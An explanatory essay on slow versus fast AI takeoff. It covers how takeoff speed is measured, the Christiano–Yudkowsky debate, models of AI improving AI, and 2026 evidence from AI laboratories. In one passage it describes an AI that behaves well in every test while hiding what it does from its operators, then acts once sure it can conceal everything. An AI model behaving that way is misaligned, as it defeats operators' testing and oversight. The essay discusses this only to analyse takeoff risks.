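# Slow AI takeoff: how gradual deployment and product testing could shape the path to full automation

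## What a slow takeoff is and how it is measured

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability, or a modest effect on the economy, to far greater ability or effect. The term is used mostly in discussions of transformative AI, which is AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. A slow takeoff lasts years or decades, and weaker systems have large effects before the strongest ones exist. A fast takeoff lasts from days to about a year, leaving little time to react between a weaker system and a far stronger one.

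In a slow takeoff, companies would sell weaker AI systems and customers would use them. Some of these products would fail publicly. Their makers could then correct the next version, and governments could write rules based on real cases. Much of the hope people place in gradual progress depends on this process, so it matters to regulators and trade unions, for example, whether "slow" means five years or fifty.

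Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, measure a takeoff from the time an AI first comes near human level. They propose two possible endpoints, one when AI far exceeds people in almost all areas and the other when AI does almost all economically productive work. They call a takeoff fast if it takes months, weeks or days, and slow if it takes years or decades. The two endpoints could be far apart because the first depends on what AI can do and the second on what people use it for, and most disagreement about how to measure a takeoff comes from this difference.

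Takeoff speed is separate from "timelines", which are forecasts of when a given level of AI will arrive. Someone can expect powerful AI to arrive soon but gradually, or late but suddenly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, collected current timelines for artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as systems able to do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Prediction markets and models based on computing power put the central date in the 2030s, but these dates don't show how long the transition will last.

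The two questions do affect each other, though. Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, points out that weaker AI systems can help with AI research. If AGI is equally hard to build in both cases, a faster takeoff means AGI arrives later, because the earlier systems did less to speed up the work. The blog Astral Codex Ten makes the same point with two curves. The curve for slow takeoff is higher than the one for fast takeoff at every point, so more powerful AI arrives sooner, with a longer run-up.

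For laws and jobs, the run-up matters most. A legislature may need several years to pass a statute, and regulators write better rules after seeing some accidents. If an occupation shrinks over twenty years, much of the decline can happen through retirement, but if it disappears in eighteen months, its workers all lose their jobs at around the same time. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes the bad case, in which change happens far faster than human institutions are built to handle and leaves no time for slow trial and error. Davidson adds that a faster takeoff gives people less time to respond to clear evidence of danger. It also gives AI progress less time to spread around the world, which makes it more likely that one company or state ends up with overwhelming power. Extra time gives people a chance to act, though they may not use it.

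### Clock time from human level to superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the simplest measure in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), which is the time it takes a machine to go from human-level general intelligence to radical superintelligence, far beyond people in all areas. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, gives his three categories. A slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one takes months or years, and a fast one takes minutes to days. Bostrom distinguished them because each permits different responses. A fast takeoff, for example, would leave no time to pass a law. He thought a fast or moderate takeoff was likely but didn't rule out a slow one.

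Bostrom's labels do not match later usage. A three-year takeoff is moderate on his scale but slow on Cotton-Barratt and Ord's, and much of what people now call slow takeoff falls in his moderate category. Two writers can therefore expect a takeoff of the same length and still appear to disagree.

His starting point, "human level", is also hard to date because machine abilities are uneven. A program may recall more than any person alive and still fail at tasks that a junior office worker can do. Daniel Kokotajlo, in a study for the research group AI Impacts, remarked that the criteria for whether a takeoff has happened are generally ambiguous.

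A further problem for anyone interested in product testing is that Bostrom's measure starts too late to include the years in which companies sell weaker-than-human systems, watch them fail and repair them. A world with thirty such years and a world with none would count as having equally slow takeoffs if the period he measures lasted equally long in both.

### The growth of world output

In 2018, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. He meant the same pattern to hold further back, with output doubling over eight years before it first doubles over two.

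Output that doubles in four years grows by about 19% a year, and output that doubles in one year grows by 100%. World output now grows by about 3% a year, which doubles it in roughly 23 years. Davidson calculated past doubling times from a long historical series, and the shortest was fifteen years, ending in 1977. Even a "slow" takeoff in Christiano's sense would double output nearly four times as fast as that.

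Christiano chose this test because he thought the real disagreement was about what the world would look like just before powerful AI arrives. He expected AI that could grow the economy by perhaps 50% a year to come first, and AI that could double it in a year to follow, probably years later. On this view, weaker systems will already have changed the world drastically by the time powerful AI arrives. People who expect a fast takeoff imagine it arriving in a world much like the present one.

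Davidson turned the test into the ratio of each doubling time to the next. If the economy takes 24 years to double, then 8, then 2, then 1, the ratios are 3, 4 and 2. He calls a ratio of 4 or more fast and a ratio of 2 or less slow. His best guess was a couple of ratios of 3 or 4, followed by ratios slightly under 2. The five doublings since 1913 all had ratios below 2, and the four before them, going back to 1100, had ratios between 2 and 3.

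Kokotajlo checked whether world output has ever failed Christiano's test by looking for periods in which it doubled in some number of years without having doubled before in four times that number. He found one clear case and one probable one. Output doubled in the thousand years from 4000 BC, though it had never before doubled within four thousand years, and it most likely did something similar between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of farming. A jump of this kind would therefore be very rare but perhaps not unprecedented. This is weak evidence, because the figures for those millennia are rough estimates with few data points, and growth over a thousand years gives little guidance about growth over four years.

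### The share of tasks that AI can do

Christiano's test has the advantages of covering the whole world and using numbers that statisticians already collect, but output depends on much besides AI. Davidson therefore distinguishes a takeoff in capabilities (how quickly AI improves as it approaches and passes human ability) from a takeoff in impact (how quickly its effect on the world grows). He thinks impact is probably more important and capability easier to forecast. His main measure, which concerns capability, is the time from when AI could readily take over 20% of cognitive tasks to when it could readily take over all of them.

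Each part of that definition does some work. A cognitive task is anything that a person could in principle do remotely, or that the brain does during physical work, so it includes a plumber's diagnosis of a leak and excludes the turning of the wrench. The tasks do not count equally. Davidson weights each one by what people earned while doing it in 2020:

weight of a task = earnings of all people while doing that task ÷ all earnings

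If two of every hundred dollars people earn are for answering customers' emails, that task makes up 2% of the total. "Readily" means that an organisation could have the AI doing the task within a year if it made this a priority, and that the effort would be worthwhile. There must also be enough computing power to run enough copies to replace the people doing the task. A task counts even if nobody has actually replaced them.

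To estimate the time, Davidson asks how much more computing it takes to train the stronger system than the weaker one, after allowing for better algorithms. He then divides that gap by the speed at which developers are crossing it. In his simplest illustration, the gap is a factor of a million. Spending on training grows at a continuous rate of 30% a year, the computing that each dollar buys at 40%, and the efficiency of algorithms at 40%. These rates add up to 110% a year, so a millionfold increase takes a little under 13 years. His central estimate of the real gap was smaller, a factor of about 10,000, and his full model lets progress speed up as investment grows and AI takes over parts of the research.

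The result was a median of about three years. His probabilities, which assume that AGI arrives by 2100, were these:

| Takeoff shorter than | Tasks across the economy | AI research tasks only | Across the economy, if AGI needs far less computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 10% | not given | not given |
| 1 year | 25% | 10% | 40% |
| 3 years | 50% | 30% | 70% |
| 10 years | 80% | 70% | 90% |

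The takeoffs in the middle column of figures are longer because they are measured from when AI can do 20% of AI research tasks, rather than 20% of the world's cognitive work. Davidson expected AI to automate AI research before the rest of the economy, so by the time it could do 20% of all cognitive work, it would be doing more than 20% of the research and progress would already have sped up. Starting from 20% of research tasks includes the slower early period and moves the median to somewhere between three and ten years. The last column shows how much the result depends on one guess, the amount of computation needed to train AGI. Davidson's central assumption was 10³⁶ arithmetical operations with the algorithms of 2020. If the figure is a hundred thousand times lower, a takeoff of under three years becomes likely.

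He described these numbers, which date from early 2023, as in flux and not robust. At the time, he judged that AI could not readily automate even 1% of tasks. He is a well-known modeller of gradual progress, and he gave about a 75% chance to a takeoff of more than one year but only a 20% chance to one of more than ten.

The measure's weakness is that no official statistic records the share of cognitive work that AI could do if organisations tried. Davidson concedes that such quantities risk being artefacts of a growth model.

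### A smooth curve can be a fast one

Davidson came to dislike the phrase "slow takeoff" for what he was modelling. People often treat "slow" and "continuous" as synonyms, but a slow takeoff takes a long time, while a continuous takeoff has no jumps and can still be fast. Astral Codex Ten compares a continuous takeoff to the face of Mount Everest, where every point is only slightly higher or lower than the point a millimetre away, but the slope is too steep to ski down safely.

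*A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* splits the economy into a part that AI drives and a part that it does not. In its example, world output starts at 100, AI produces 1% of it, and everything else grows at the ordinary 3% a year. The AI part triples every year in one version and grows tenfold every year in the other.

| Year | Everything else | AI part, tripling | Total | Growth | AI part, tenfold | Total | Growth |
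|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.0 | 1 | 100.0 | | 1 | 100.0 | |
| 1 | 102.0 | 3 | 105.0 | 5% | 10 | 112.0 | 12% |
| 2 | 105.0 | 9 | 114.0 | 9% | 100 | 205.0 | 83% |
| 3 | 108.2 | 27 | 135.2 | 19% | 1,000 | 1,108.2 | 440% |
| 4 | 111.4 | 81 | 192.4 | 42% | | | |
| 5 | 114.8 | 243 | 357.8 | 86% | | | |
| 6 | 118.2 | 729 | 847.2 | 137% | | | |

The tripling economy easily passes Christiano's test for a slow takeoff when measured in whole years. Output more than triples between year 1 and year 5, and year 6 is the first in which it doubles. But the test allows an interval to begin on any day, and measured that way the economy passes by only about two months. The earliest four-year doubling ends about a month after the end of year 4, and the earliest twelve-month doubling begins about two months after that.

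In the tenfold economy, the earliest twelve-month doubling begins about a month after the end of year 1. If both parts had grown at the same rates beforehand, output would have risen by only 26% over the preceding four years, with almost half of that coming from the ordinary 3% growth. This takeoff fails the test, even though the AI part still grows along a plain exponential, with no kink or breakthrough. To pass, the AI part must grow by less than about 3.2 times a year. Its starting share of 1% affects only when the doubling happens, not whether the takeoff passes.

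People in the tripling economy would see growth of 5% in the first year, which would look like a good year, and 9% in the second. Three years later, output would be growing by 86%. Even in this slow takeoff, a government that waited for the growth statistics to become alarming would have only two or three years to act.

The example simplifies a lot by adding AI's output to the output of everything else, as if neither depended on the other. If people and machines get more done together than they would apart, weaker AI raises output earlier and the takeoff is more gradual. Christiano thought there was perhaps a 30% chance that one effect of this kind would by itself make the takeoff clearly slow. Others think the effect is too small to matter. Christiano first put the probability of a fast takeoff, by his own test, at 30%, and later raised it to between 40% and 50%. Nearly all of the probability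 was in scenarios close to the boundary between slow and fast, such as the ones in the table, so his view of the future changed less than the increase might suggest.

### Whether output is the right thing to measure

The main objection to Christiano's test is that AI could become decisive before it shows up in gross domestic product (GDP). Davidson, who uses GDP himself, concedes that it lags behind capability and that economic signs may appear long after somebody has built dangerous systems. He credits Kokotajlo with a similar argument, roughly that people should care about the point after which they can no longer do much to reduce the risk from AI. Kokotajlo sees no strong reason to think that the abilities that would bring about that point are the same ones that would speed up the world economy, or that both would take effect equally quickly.

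AI could shift political or military power before it speeds up economic growth. For growth to accelerate across the economy, AI has to be cheaper than the workers it replaces, and firms have to design products and build factories. A single system that costs a million dollars a day to run is useless for that, but it might be worth the money to a political faction or an army. Kokotajlo compares this to European conquest. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world output did not accelerate much until around 1850.

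Output can also fail to reflect large advances in AI. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of "slow takeoff"* raises the possibility that governments will keep AI from changing fields such as housing and medicine, so that very capable systems exist without making anyone much richer. In Davidson's growth model, unlimited mental labour raises output only about fourfold if buildings, machines and technology stay fixed.

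The way statisticians compare prices can also make large differences in what AI can do almost disappear from the figures. Suppose the goods people buy fall into two halves that cost $50 each. If AI cuts the cost of one half to a tenth, the whole basket costs $55 and the same money buys 1.8 times as much. If AI cuts that cost a thousand times further, to a ten-thousandth of the original, the basket costs just over $50 and the same money buys about twice as much.

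Christiano and Davidson reasonably defend measuring takeoff by economic output. Christiano regards output as a good barometer for other large effects, including military advantage, and Davidson uses GDP because it goes along with military power, technological progress and a civilisation's total productive capacity. Christiano also expects AI products to have much shorter development cycles than earlier inventions, so companies could put a system to work, and it could affect the economy, in the months or years before a much better one appears. He answered Kokotajlo's historical parallel with British population figures. Britain's population grew by about 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500, already quick for the time, and by 0.39% a year over the next two centuries, so unusual growth was visible in Britain well before 1700. Kokotajlo accepted that this weakened his parallel, though not his conclusion.

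The objection seems right about warning, since GDP may not reveal a dangerous system until it is too late, and in the worst case would never reveal it. Astral Codex Ten describes a school of thought, centred on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that expects AI to rise suddenly and catastrophically. On that view, growth might stay near 5% a year until an AI killed everyone, and the one-year doubling in Christiano's test would never happen. In milder cases, the strength of the objection depends on how long firms take to adopt useful systems. If the delay is short, output is a tolerable guide.

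Kokotajlo prefers to define a slow takeoff by the features that make people want one. In his sense, a takeoff is slower to the extent that small failures come before catastrophic ones, the important systems differ from one another, many people are worried, several groups are in the lead, and the world has already become strange by the crucial period. Slowness in this sense is much harder to measure than a growth rate, but the definition separates questions that a single number combines. For example, a world could have many small failures to learn from but only one company in the lead.

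### Slow by one clock and fast by another

The measures can give different results for the same events. Suppose AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks in year 0 and all of them in year 6, with superintelligence eight months later. Licensing rules and cautious customers keep most AI out of use, so world output grows by 4% a year until the end of year 7. Then those barriers disappear and output doubles in year 8.

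Davidson's measure gives six years, which is slow in the ordinary sense and twice his median. Bostrom's measure gives eight months, which he would call moderate and Cotton-Barratt and Ord would call fast. The takeoff is also fast by Christiano's test, because output rose by only about 17% in the four years before it doubled in a single year. By year 7, AI had been improving gradually for years, but the economy had barely changed.

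In the opposite case, a system goes from human level to superintelligence in five days, but regulators, safety concerns and a shortage of equipment hold back its use for decades. This is a fast takeoff by Bostrom's measure of elapsed time. Output might still grow so slowly that it doubles in eight years, then in four, and only much later in one. Davidson allows for both patterns. He expected that, if people managed to keep AGI under control, the capability would take about three years, and AI would take about ten to go from actually doing 20% of economic tasks to doing more than 95%.

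Expert surveys show a similar gap. In the one Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Such machines could by definition do all the work, so much of the 69-year gap is presumably the time needed to deploy them. Some of it may come from the survey's wording, since framing the same question differently can shift answers by ten or fifteen years.

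The best measure of takeoff speed depends on the risk being considered. A system that can help somebody build a weapon is dangerous once it exists, even if it has no paying customers, so rules against that danger have to keep pace with capability. Wages and dismissals follow deployment, which is slower, because a worker loses a job to a machine only after an employer has installed it.

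## Why progress might be gradual and why it might be sudden

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated how quickly AI would change the world. Hanson expected it to take decades, with many people inventing technologies that built on one another, as in the Industrial Revolution. Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expected a human-like AI to become superintelligent within a few hours to a few years, helped by extra hardware and self-improvement. Hanson imagined the first such AIs as copies of human brains, which looks less likely now. Paul Christiano has since become the main defender of gradual progress.

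Christiano (2018) set out his full argument in *Takeoff speeds*. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) later discussed it online, with Yudkowsky objecting section by section and Christiano answering.

### Christiano's three premises

Christiano argues that a slightly worse version of a powerful AI system is easier to build than the system itself, so somebody will build it sooner. He expects this version to be very valuable already, with effects on growth and military strength almost as large as the full system's. He also expects developers to foresee this value and invest heavily, so that competitors will have found most of the easy improvements and no single project can make a large gain at once. If these premises hold, takeoff will be slow by his measure, economic output.

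He gives the example of a company that could raise enough money to train an AI capable of taking over the world. Six months earlier, it would almost certainly have been worthwhile for somebody to raise half as much and train a weaker AI that could transform the world, because its owner would collect six months of enormous profits. The same reasoning applies to the six months before that, and so on back to systems of ordinary value.

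Christiano's version of gradual progress still speeds up a great deal. He expects AI to double the overall pace of AI research at some point, and thinks the pace might double again six months later and again three months after that. He finds it implausible that AI would overtake human researchers from far behind. He thinks AI will take over the research when it is about as fast as the people doing it, and that its impact might then double in about a year. He asked Yudkowsky why AI would overtake people only once it could double its ability in ten seconds.

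### Whether a near miss is worth anything

Yudkowsky agrees that a weaker AI will exist first, but he thinks it may come only a little earlier and achieve very little. An hour before the first nuclear reactor worked, it was close to working but useless as a source of power. The Wright brothers built prototypes before the Flyer, but these were not aeroplanes that flew at a fifth of the Flyer's speed. An early design can contain 95% of a later design's ideas and have almost none of its effect. Yudkowsky asked where to find the company that had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's market value, or the cryptocurrency that came a year before Bitcoin and handled a tenth as many transactions.

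Christiano answered that his argument depends on what an earlier system can do, not on what share of the ideas it contains. If one AI could improve itself to superintelligence in a day, he argued, an AI from several years earlier could have done the same in a month, and the takeoff would have begun with the earlier AI.

One of Yudkowsky's examples is harder to answer in this way. An AI that could hide 95% of what it was doing from its operators would do nothing suspicious, because they would catch it. Once it was certain it could hide everything, it could act, so a small gain in ability would completely change its behaviour. Competition between developers cannot smooth out this jump, because it comes from what the AI chooses to do with an ability that grew gradually. This also matters for product testing, since the product would behave well in every test before the change.

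Yudkowsky and Christiano spent longest on chimpanzees. The step from rhesus monkey to chimpanzee and the step from chimpanzee to human each multiplied the number of neurons by about four, but only the second led to mathematics and spacecraft. The second step was also quick. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an account of the debate on Astral Codex Ten, notes that it took about seven million of the 500 million years since complex animals appeared. The same fraction of the history of AI, counted from 1955, is about one year. The post calls this comparison forced, but it shows why the example is awkward for Christiano, who expects gradual progress.

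Christiano replied that evolution selected chimpanzees for success at being chimpanzees, not for science or engineering, so a simple change could greatly increase their technical ability. AI developers constantly try to make their systems more useful, so they would pick up such a gain as soon as it was available. Astral Codex Ten compares the chimpanzee to a company that makes excellent products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. Sales jump from almost nothing to millions when the company sets one up, but few companies make that mistake in the first place.

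Yudkowsky pointed out that evolution selected early humans for chipping handaxes and outwitting one another, not for engineering, yet the same brains turned out to be capable of building a nuclear plant. Some fairly small change to a chimpanzee-like mind must therefore produce very general ability, and AI developers might find a similar change before their narrower products had spread through the economy. The example shows that such a jump is possible, but it is much weaker evidence of how likely one is in an industry that is searching for it. The Astral Codex Ten writer was persuaded that it deserves little weight.

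The disagreement is partly about what to measure. The same writer imagines an AI whose IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, a minor journal publishes a paper about it, and in the year it goes from 66 to 200, it transforms society, even though the growth rate is the same. Gwern Branwen, a writer who commented on the published debate, made the point with real language models. Researchers had long scored these models on how well they predict the next word of a text, and the scores improved fairly steadily, but researchers couldn't tell from the scores when a model would become useful. Christiano offered to predict gradual change in whatever Yudkowsky considered important, such as the jobs AI does or the money people pay for it.

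### Competition, profit and regulation

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, was far stronger than earlier Go programs, and Yudkowsky treats it as a clear break in the trend. Christiano attributes the jump to a large laboratory entering a field that had been left to individual programmers. Spending and performance both rose abruptly, though he estimated the leap at only a few years of ordinary progress. He expected companies to have invested trillions of dollars in AI before it became transformative, which would leave few such neglected areas. He said his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if an industry that had spent $100 billion in its whole history spent $1 trillion in a single year.

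Yudkowsky doubted that weaker AI could earn the money. He said researchers could already design a vaccine in a day, but getting permission to sell it took years. Similarly, an AI company might have the technology for a true self-driving car, but the world might end a few years before the company got approval to sell it. On this view, laws prevent moderately clever AI from changing much, and the first AI to have a large effect is one powerful enough to ignore them.

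Christiano replied that better AI could help make many things, including factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment and power lines. Some governments might forbid such uses, but he thought it unlikely that all would. He also conceded that Yudkowsky's position removed the easiest way to test their disagreement. If regulation stops weaker AI from earning much, low earnings don't indicate how close stronger AI is.

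Events since 2021 suggest that Yudkowsky was too pessimistic about earnings, at least for software. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) cites estimates that AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year. In 2021 Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about whether Codex, OpenAI's early programming assistant, was useful at all. Christiano called it almost useless and predicted a series of slightly better assistants that would eventually speed up programming a great deal, which is what happened. This doesn't refute Yudkowsky, who had named programming as a relatively unregulated business where income could jump, and had said that neither a stagnating Codex nor a rapidly improving one would surprise him much. Christiano complained that someone who allows for so many outcomes beforehand cannot claim afterwards that events proved him right.

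The complaint is fair, but it is hard to see what Yudkowsky could have offered. Christiano expects steady growth, and Yudkowsky expects steady growth followed by a sudden end, so their forecasts are almost the same until the end. Months later they did find one question to bet on, whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Yudkowsky thought this only slightly more likely than Christiano did, so either result could shift a reader's opinion only a little.

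Christiano also conceded that a sudden takeoff would be very likely if people were unwilling or unable to use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to what the AI could do, and then one day became willing. A rule that kept AI out of AI research for several years and then lapsed could therefore cause a jump that gradual progress would have avoided.

### A simple model of AI improving AI

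Yudkowsky expects a sudden takeoff mainly because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. Christiano replies that AI that is mediocre at improving AI will come before AI that is great at it.

Let A be the level of AI software, measured so that doubling A doubles the amount of research that AI can do in a month. Let R be all the research done so far. The model has two rules:

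A = R^r

research done per month is proportional to A

The exponent r describes how much additional research raises A. If r is 2, doubling total research quadruples A. If r is 0.5, the easy discoveries run out quickly, and doubling A takes four times as much total research.

Each doubling of A requires 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the previous doubling did. The AI is also twice as good by then, so it gets through the work twice as fast. The time for one doubling, divided by the time for the doubling before it, is therefore:

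2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^((1−r)/r)

Suppose the first doubling takes twelve months. With r = 2, each doubling takes about 71% as long as the last, so the next two take 8.5 and 6 months. With r = 1, every doubling takes twelve months. With r = 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, so the next two take 24 and 48 months.

| Doublings of A so far | Improvement | Months elapsed, r = 2 | Months elapsed, r = 1 | Months elapsed, r = 0.5 |
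|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 4 times | 20.5 | 24 | 36 |
| 3 | 8 times | 26.5 | 36 | 84 |
| 4 | 16 times | 30.7 | 48 | 180 |
| 5 | 32 times | 33.7 | 60 | 372 |
| 10 | 1,024 times | 39.7 | 120 | 12,276 |

The doubling times in the r = 2 column shrink so quickly that their sum never passes 41 months, and the formula makes A infinite at that point. A can't become infinite in reality, so some limit that the model leaves out must apply first. Before then, the software improves 32-fold in 33.7 months and another 32-fold in the next six, so anyone who had spent the first two years learning how to regulate it would have to deal with five of these ten doublings in half a year. In the r = 0.5 column, a thousandfold improvement takes more than a thousand years, even though AI does all the research.

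AI progress can therefore slow down even after AI fully automates its own improvement. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any person could design still better machines, and that an intelligence explosion would unquestionably follow. In this model, the explosion follows only if r is greater than 1.

Yudkowsky answered Christiano's point about mediocre self-improvement with an analogy to nuclear reactors. If each neutron in a reactor produces 0.999 new ones on average, the reaction dies out, and if it produces 1.001, the reaction grows without limit. The two reactors are almost identical, but after ten thousand generations the reaction has grown about 22,000-fold in one and shrunk by the same factor in the other. By this analogy, self-improvement would go from mediocre to great when it crossed a similar threshold, perhaps within a month or even an hour.

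The model has such a line at r = 1, but growth just above it is almost the same as growth just below it. Ten doublings take ten years, to within a month, whether r is 0.999 or 1.001. Even at r = 0.9 and r = 1.1, they take about 14.5 and 7.7 years. A tiny difference compounds almost at once in a reactor because many generations of neutrons pass every second, while each round of improvement in this example takes around a year. Yudkowsky's analogy holds if AI can complete a round in minutes or hours, but fails if a round takes months. How long a round takes depends largely on factors the model omits.

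### What slows a round of improvement down

The transistor density of computer chips used to double roughly every eighteen months. Yudkowsky once asked whether the next doubling would still take that long if chip designers could think a million times faster. Dividing eighteen months by a million gives 47 seconds. The Astral Codex Ten writer agrees that it would take less than eighteen months, but adds that other inputs would then limit the pace. For example, designers would still have to wait for factories to make the chips.

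Like the factory, AI research needs more than one input. The model makes research proportional to A alone, but AI researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10% of its research computing in 2024 for the final training of its products and about 90% for experiments. If experiments and researchers cannot replace each other, the main effect of suddenly adding a million excellent AI researchers to a laboratory will be longer waits for its chips. Economists have tried to measure how far one can replace the other, but the results are inconclusive.

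Better algorithms may also need larger training runs to deliver their full benefit. One study that Cunningham and colleagues discuss found that algorithms for the first stage of training improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. In an extreme case, a laboratory that discovered far better algorithms but bought no more chips would gain little after a certain point. Chips also need sites and electricity, and local opposition stopped at least twenty American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

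Progress could also come in spurts, because AI is likely to be better at some parts of the research than at others. Suppose training a model consists of two processes that each use half the computing, and AI cuts one of them to almost nothing while the other stays the same. Total computing falls by almost half and then stops falling, however much better AI gets at the first process. Some parts also have a limit on how much they can improve. For example, code that already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity can at most double in speed.

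The model omits an economic loop that would speed up the research loop. Better AI brings in more revenue and investment, which buy more chips and data, and these make better AI. Cunningham and colleagues think this economic loop is slower than the research loop but already under way within individual companies.

In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026), Hendrik Luuk, who works in research at the drug company Pfizer, argues that intelligence helps people choose which hypothesis to test but does not make the test any quicker. For example, physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 but could not confirm it until 2012.

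He models a researcher who picks the best available hypothesis with probability β and otherwise picks one at random. If a fraction p of the hypotheses are productive, a researcher with a high β finds the next productive one faster than a researcher with a low β by this factor:

speed-up = [β_high + (1 − β_high)p] ÷ [β_low + (1 − β_low)p]

If half of the hypotheses are productive, a superintelligent researcher with β = 0.9 is only 1.7 times as fast as an ordinary one with β = 0.1, because the ordinary one often succeeds by luck. If one in ten is productive, the superintelligent researcher is 4.8 times as fast. However rare productive hypotheses become, the ratio of their speeds never exceeds 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9.

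Luuk then simulated such researchers in several settings, running each a hundred times. When each test took a hundred times as long, as he assumed for physical experiments, even a researcher who always chose the best hypothesis needed 902 units of time to finish, compared with 9.4 in the digital setting. The superintelligent researcher's advantage over the ordinary one was 1.8-fold on an easy task and 7.5-fold on a hard one. It grew because the ordinary researcher took longer on the hard task, while the superintelligent researcher's time barely changed, from 12 steps to 13. A superintelligent researcher could therefore have a large advantage over people and still make slow progress.

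The simulation's limit of 9 follows directly from the values of 0.9 and 0.1 that Luuk chose, so it is not good evidence for a particular number. He also assumed that intelligence cannot shorten a test. A cleverer researcher might still design one experiment that settles ten questions, or learn enough from old data to skip some experiments. Luuk acknowledges that the model leaves out knowledge gained by reasoning alone or by combining earlier results. But the underlying point doesn't depend on the simulation, because some tests take a fixed amount of time, such as a drug trial that has to follow patients for two years.

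He makes an exception for purely digital work, in which tests run at the speed of computers and many can run at once. The exception is large because it includes AI research, which needs no patients or particle accelerators. Testing a new training method does require chips, sometimes a great many of them for weeks, so the shortage of computing described above slows AI research somewhat, as slow experiments do in other fields. Progress will probably be uneven, with software improving quickly while medicine, materials and machinery improve only as fast as people and robots can test them.

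### Whether the loop sustains itself yet

Cunningham and colleagues, a group of economists and AI researchers led by Tom Cunningham of the evaluation organisation METR, tried to work out how strong the loop is now. They ask whether progress would keep accelerating if the number of human researchers and the supply of chips stopped growing. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration, and it requires three quantities to multiply to more than 1:

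return to research × extra research effort per unit of AI capability × extra capability per unit of better algorithms > 1

The return to research, which corresponds to r in the simple model, is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency and effort have each roughly tripled every year, so the paper sets the return at 1. It measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that the research organisation Epoch AI calculates from many tests. Multiplying algorithmic efficiency by about 2.7 adds 6.5 points to the score, so the condition is met if each additional point raises research effort by at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%.

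They estimate that the actual figure is about 9% a point. Claude Opus 4.8, a model from the AI company Anthropic, scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made programmers any faster. In 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out at 9% a point, compounded. A figure of 15% a point would have required at least a ninefold gain.

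On these figures, the simple model is also far from present conditions. It assumes that doubling software quality doubles research effort, but at 9% a point, a doubling raises research effort by a little under half. If people and chips stayed constant, progress would slow down, with successive doublings taking roughly 12, 16 and 22 months.

The estimate is rough, with errors in both directions. Employees reported the fourfold gain themselves in a survey about a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, and the authors think it is very probably too high. A separate METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of between 1.4 and 2 times, which would give only 2% to 4% a point. Labour is also just one input to research, so total output rises by less than workers' productivity.

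However, the threshold could be lower than 15%. That figure assumes threefold annual growth in algorithmic efficiency, based on a study published in 2024, but the paper also lists a 2026 estimate of tenfold growth across the whole process of building a model. Tenfold growth would lower the threshold to about 7%, and the fourfold gain would then pass it, but a twofold gain would not. It therefore looks more likely than not that the loop does not yet sustain itself, but this conclusion depends on two numbers that only the laboratories could determine. The 9% is also an average since early 2025, and the authors believe the current value is higher and still rising.

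### The evidence from 2026

If AI were greatly speeding up AI research, the capability index should be rising faster each year. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best score had risen 14 points a year since September 2024. The top score went from 150 for OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for its GPT-6 Astra thirteen months later, which is about 16 points a year. The rate has been close to steady for two years, but an earlier Epoch analysis found that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before.

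Ordinary growth in inputs seems enough to explain a slope of this size. The computing used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year over the long run, and if algorithms improve threefold a year, the combined growth is 12- to 15-fold a year. By the relationship that Cunningham and colleagues use, this should add 16 to 18 points a year, slightly more than Epoch has recorded. The comparison is crude because good data on training since 2024 are scarce, but it shows no obvious extra progress that would take a powerful new feedback loop to explain. Still, a steady index can't rule out a sudden change in what the systems can do, as Branwen's objection about word prediction shows.

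Figures from inside the laboratories have risen much faster. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude, supervised by people, led under 1% of the company's AI research and development in February and 26% in August. When Anthropic compared Claude with human researchers at choosing the next step in a research project, its 2025 models made the better choice half of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. The amount of code each Anthropic engineer added per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used to run AI programmers had grown a hundredfold in six months.

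Companies reported all of these numbers themselves, and they benefit from appearing to be ahead. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind the 26%, and lines of code are a poor measure of progress. Even if the numbers are accurate, they imply less acceleration than they might suggest at first. If Claude took over 26% of the work and nothing else changed, the same staff could get through about 35% more. To double the pace, Claude would have to take over half the work, and experiments would have to keep up. Anthropic has reported no sustained twofold acceleration in its progress, which is more credible than the 26% because it is less flattering to the company.

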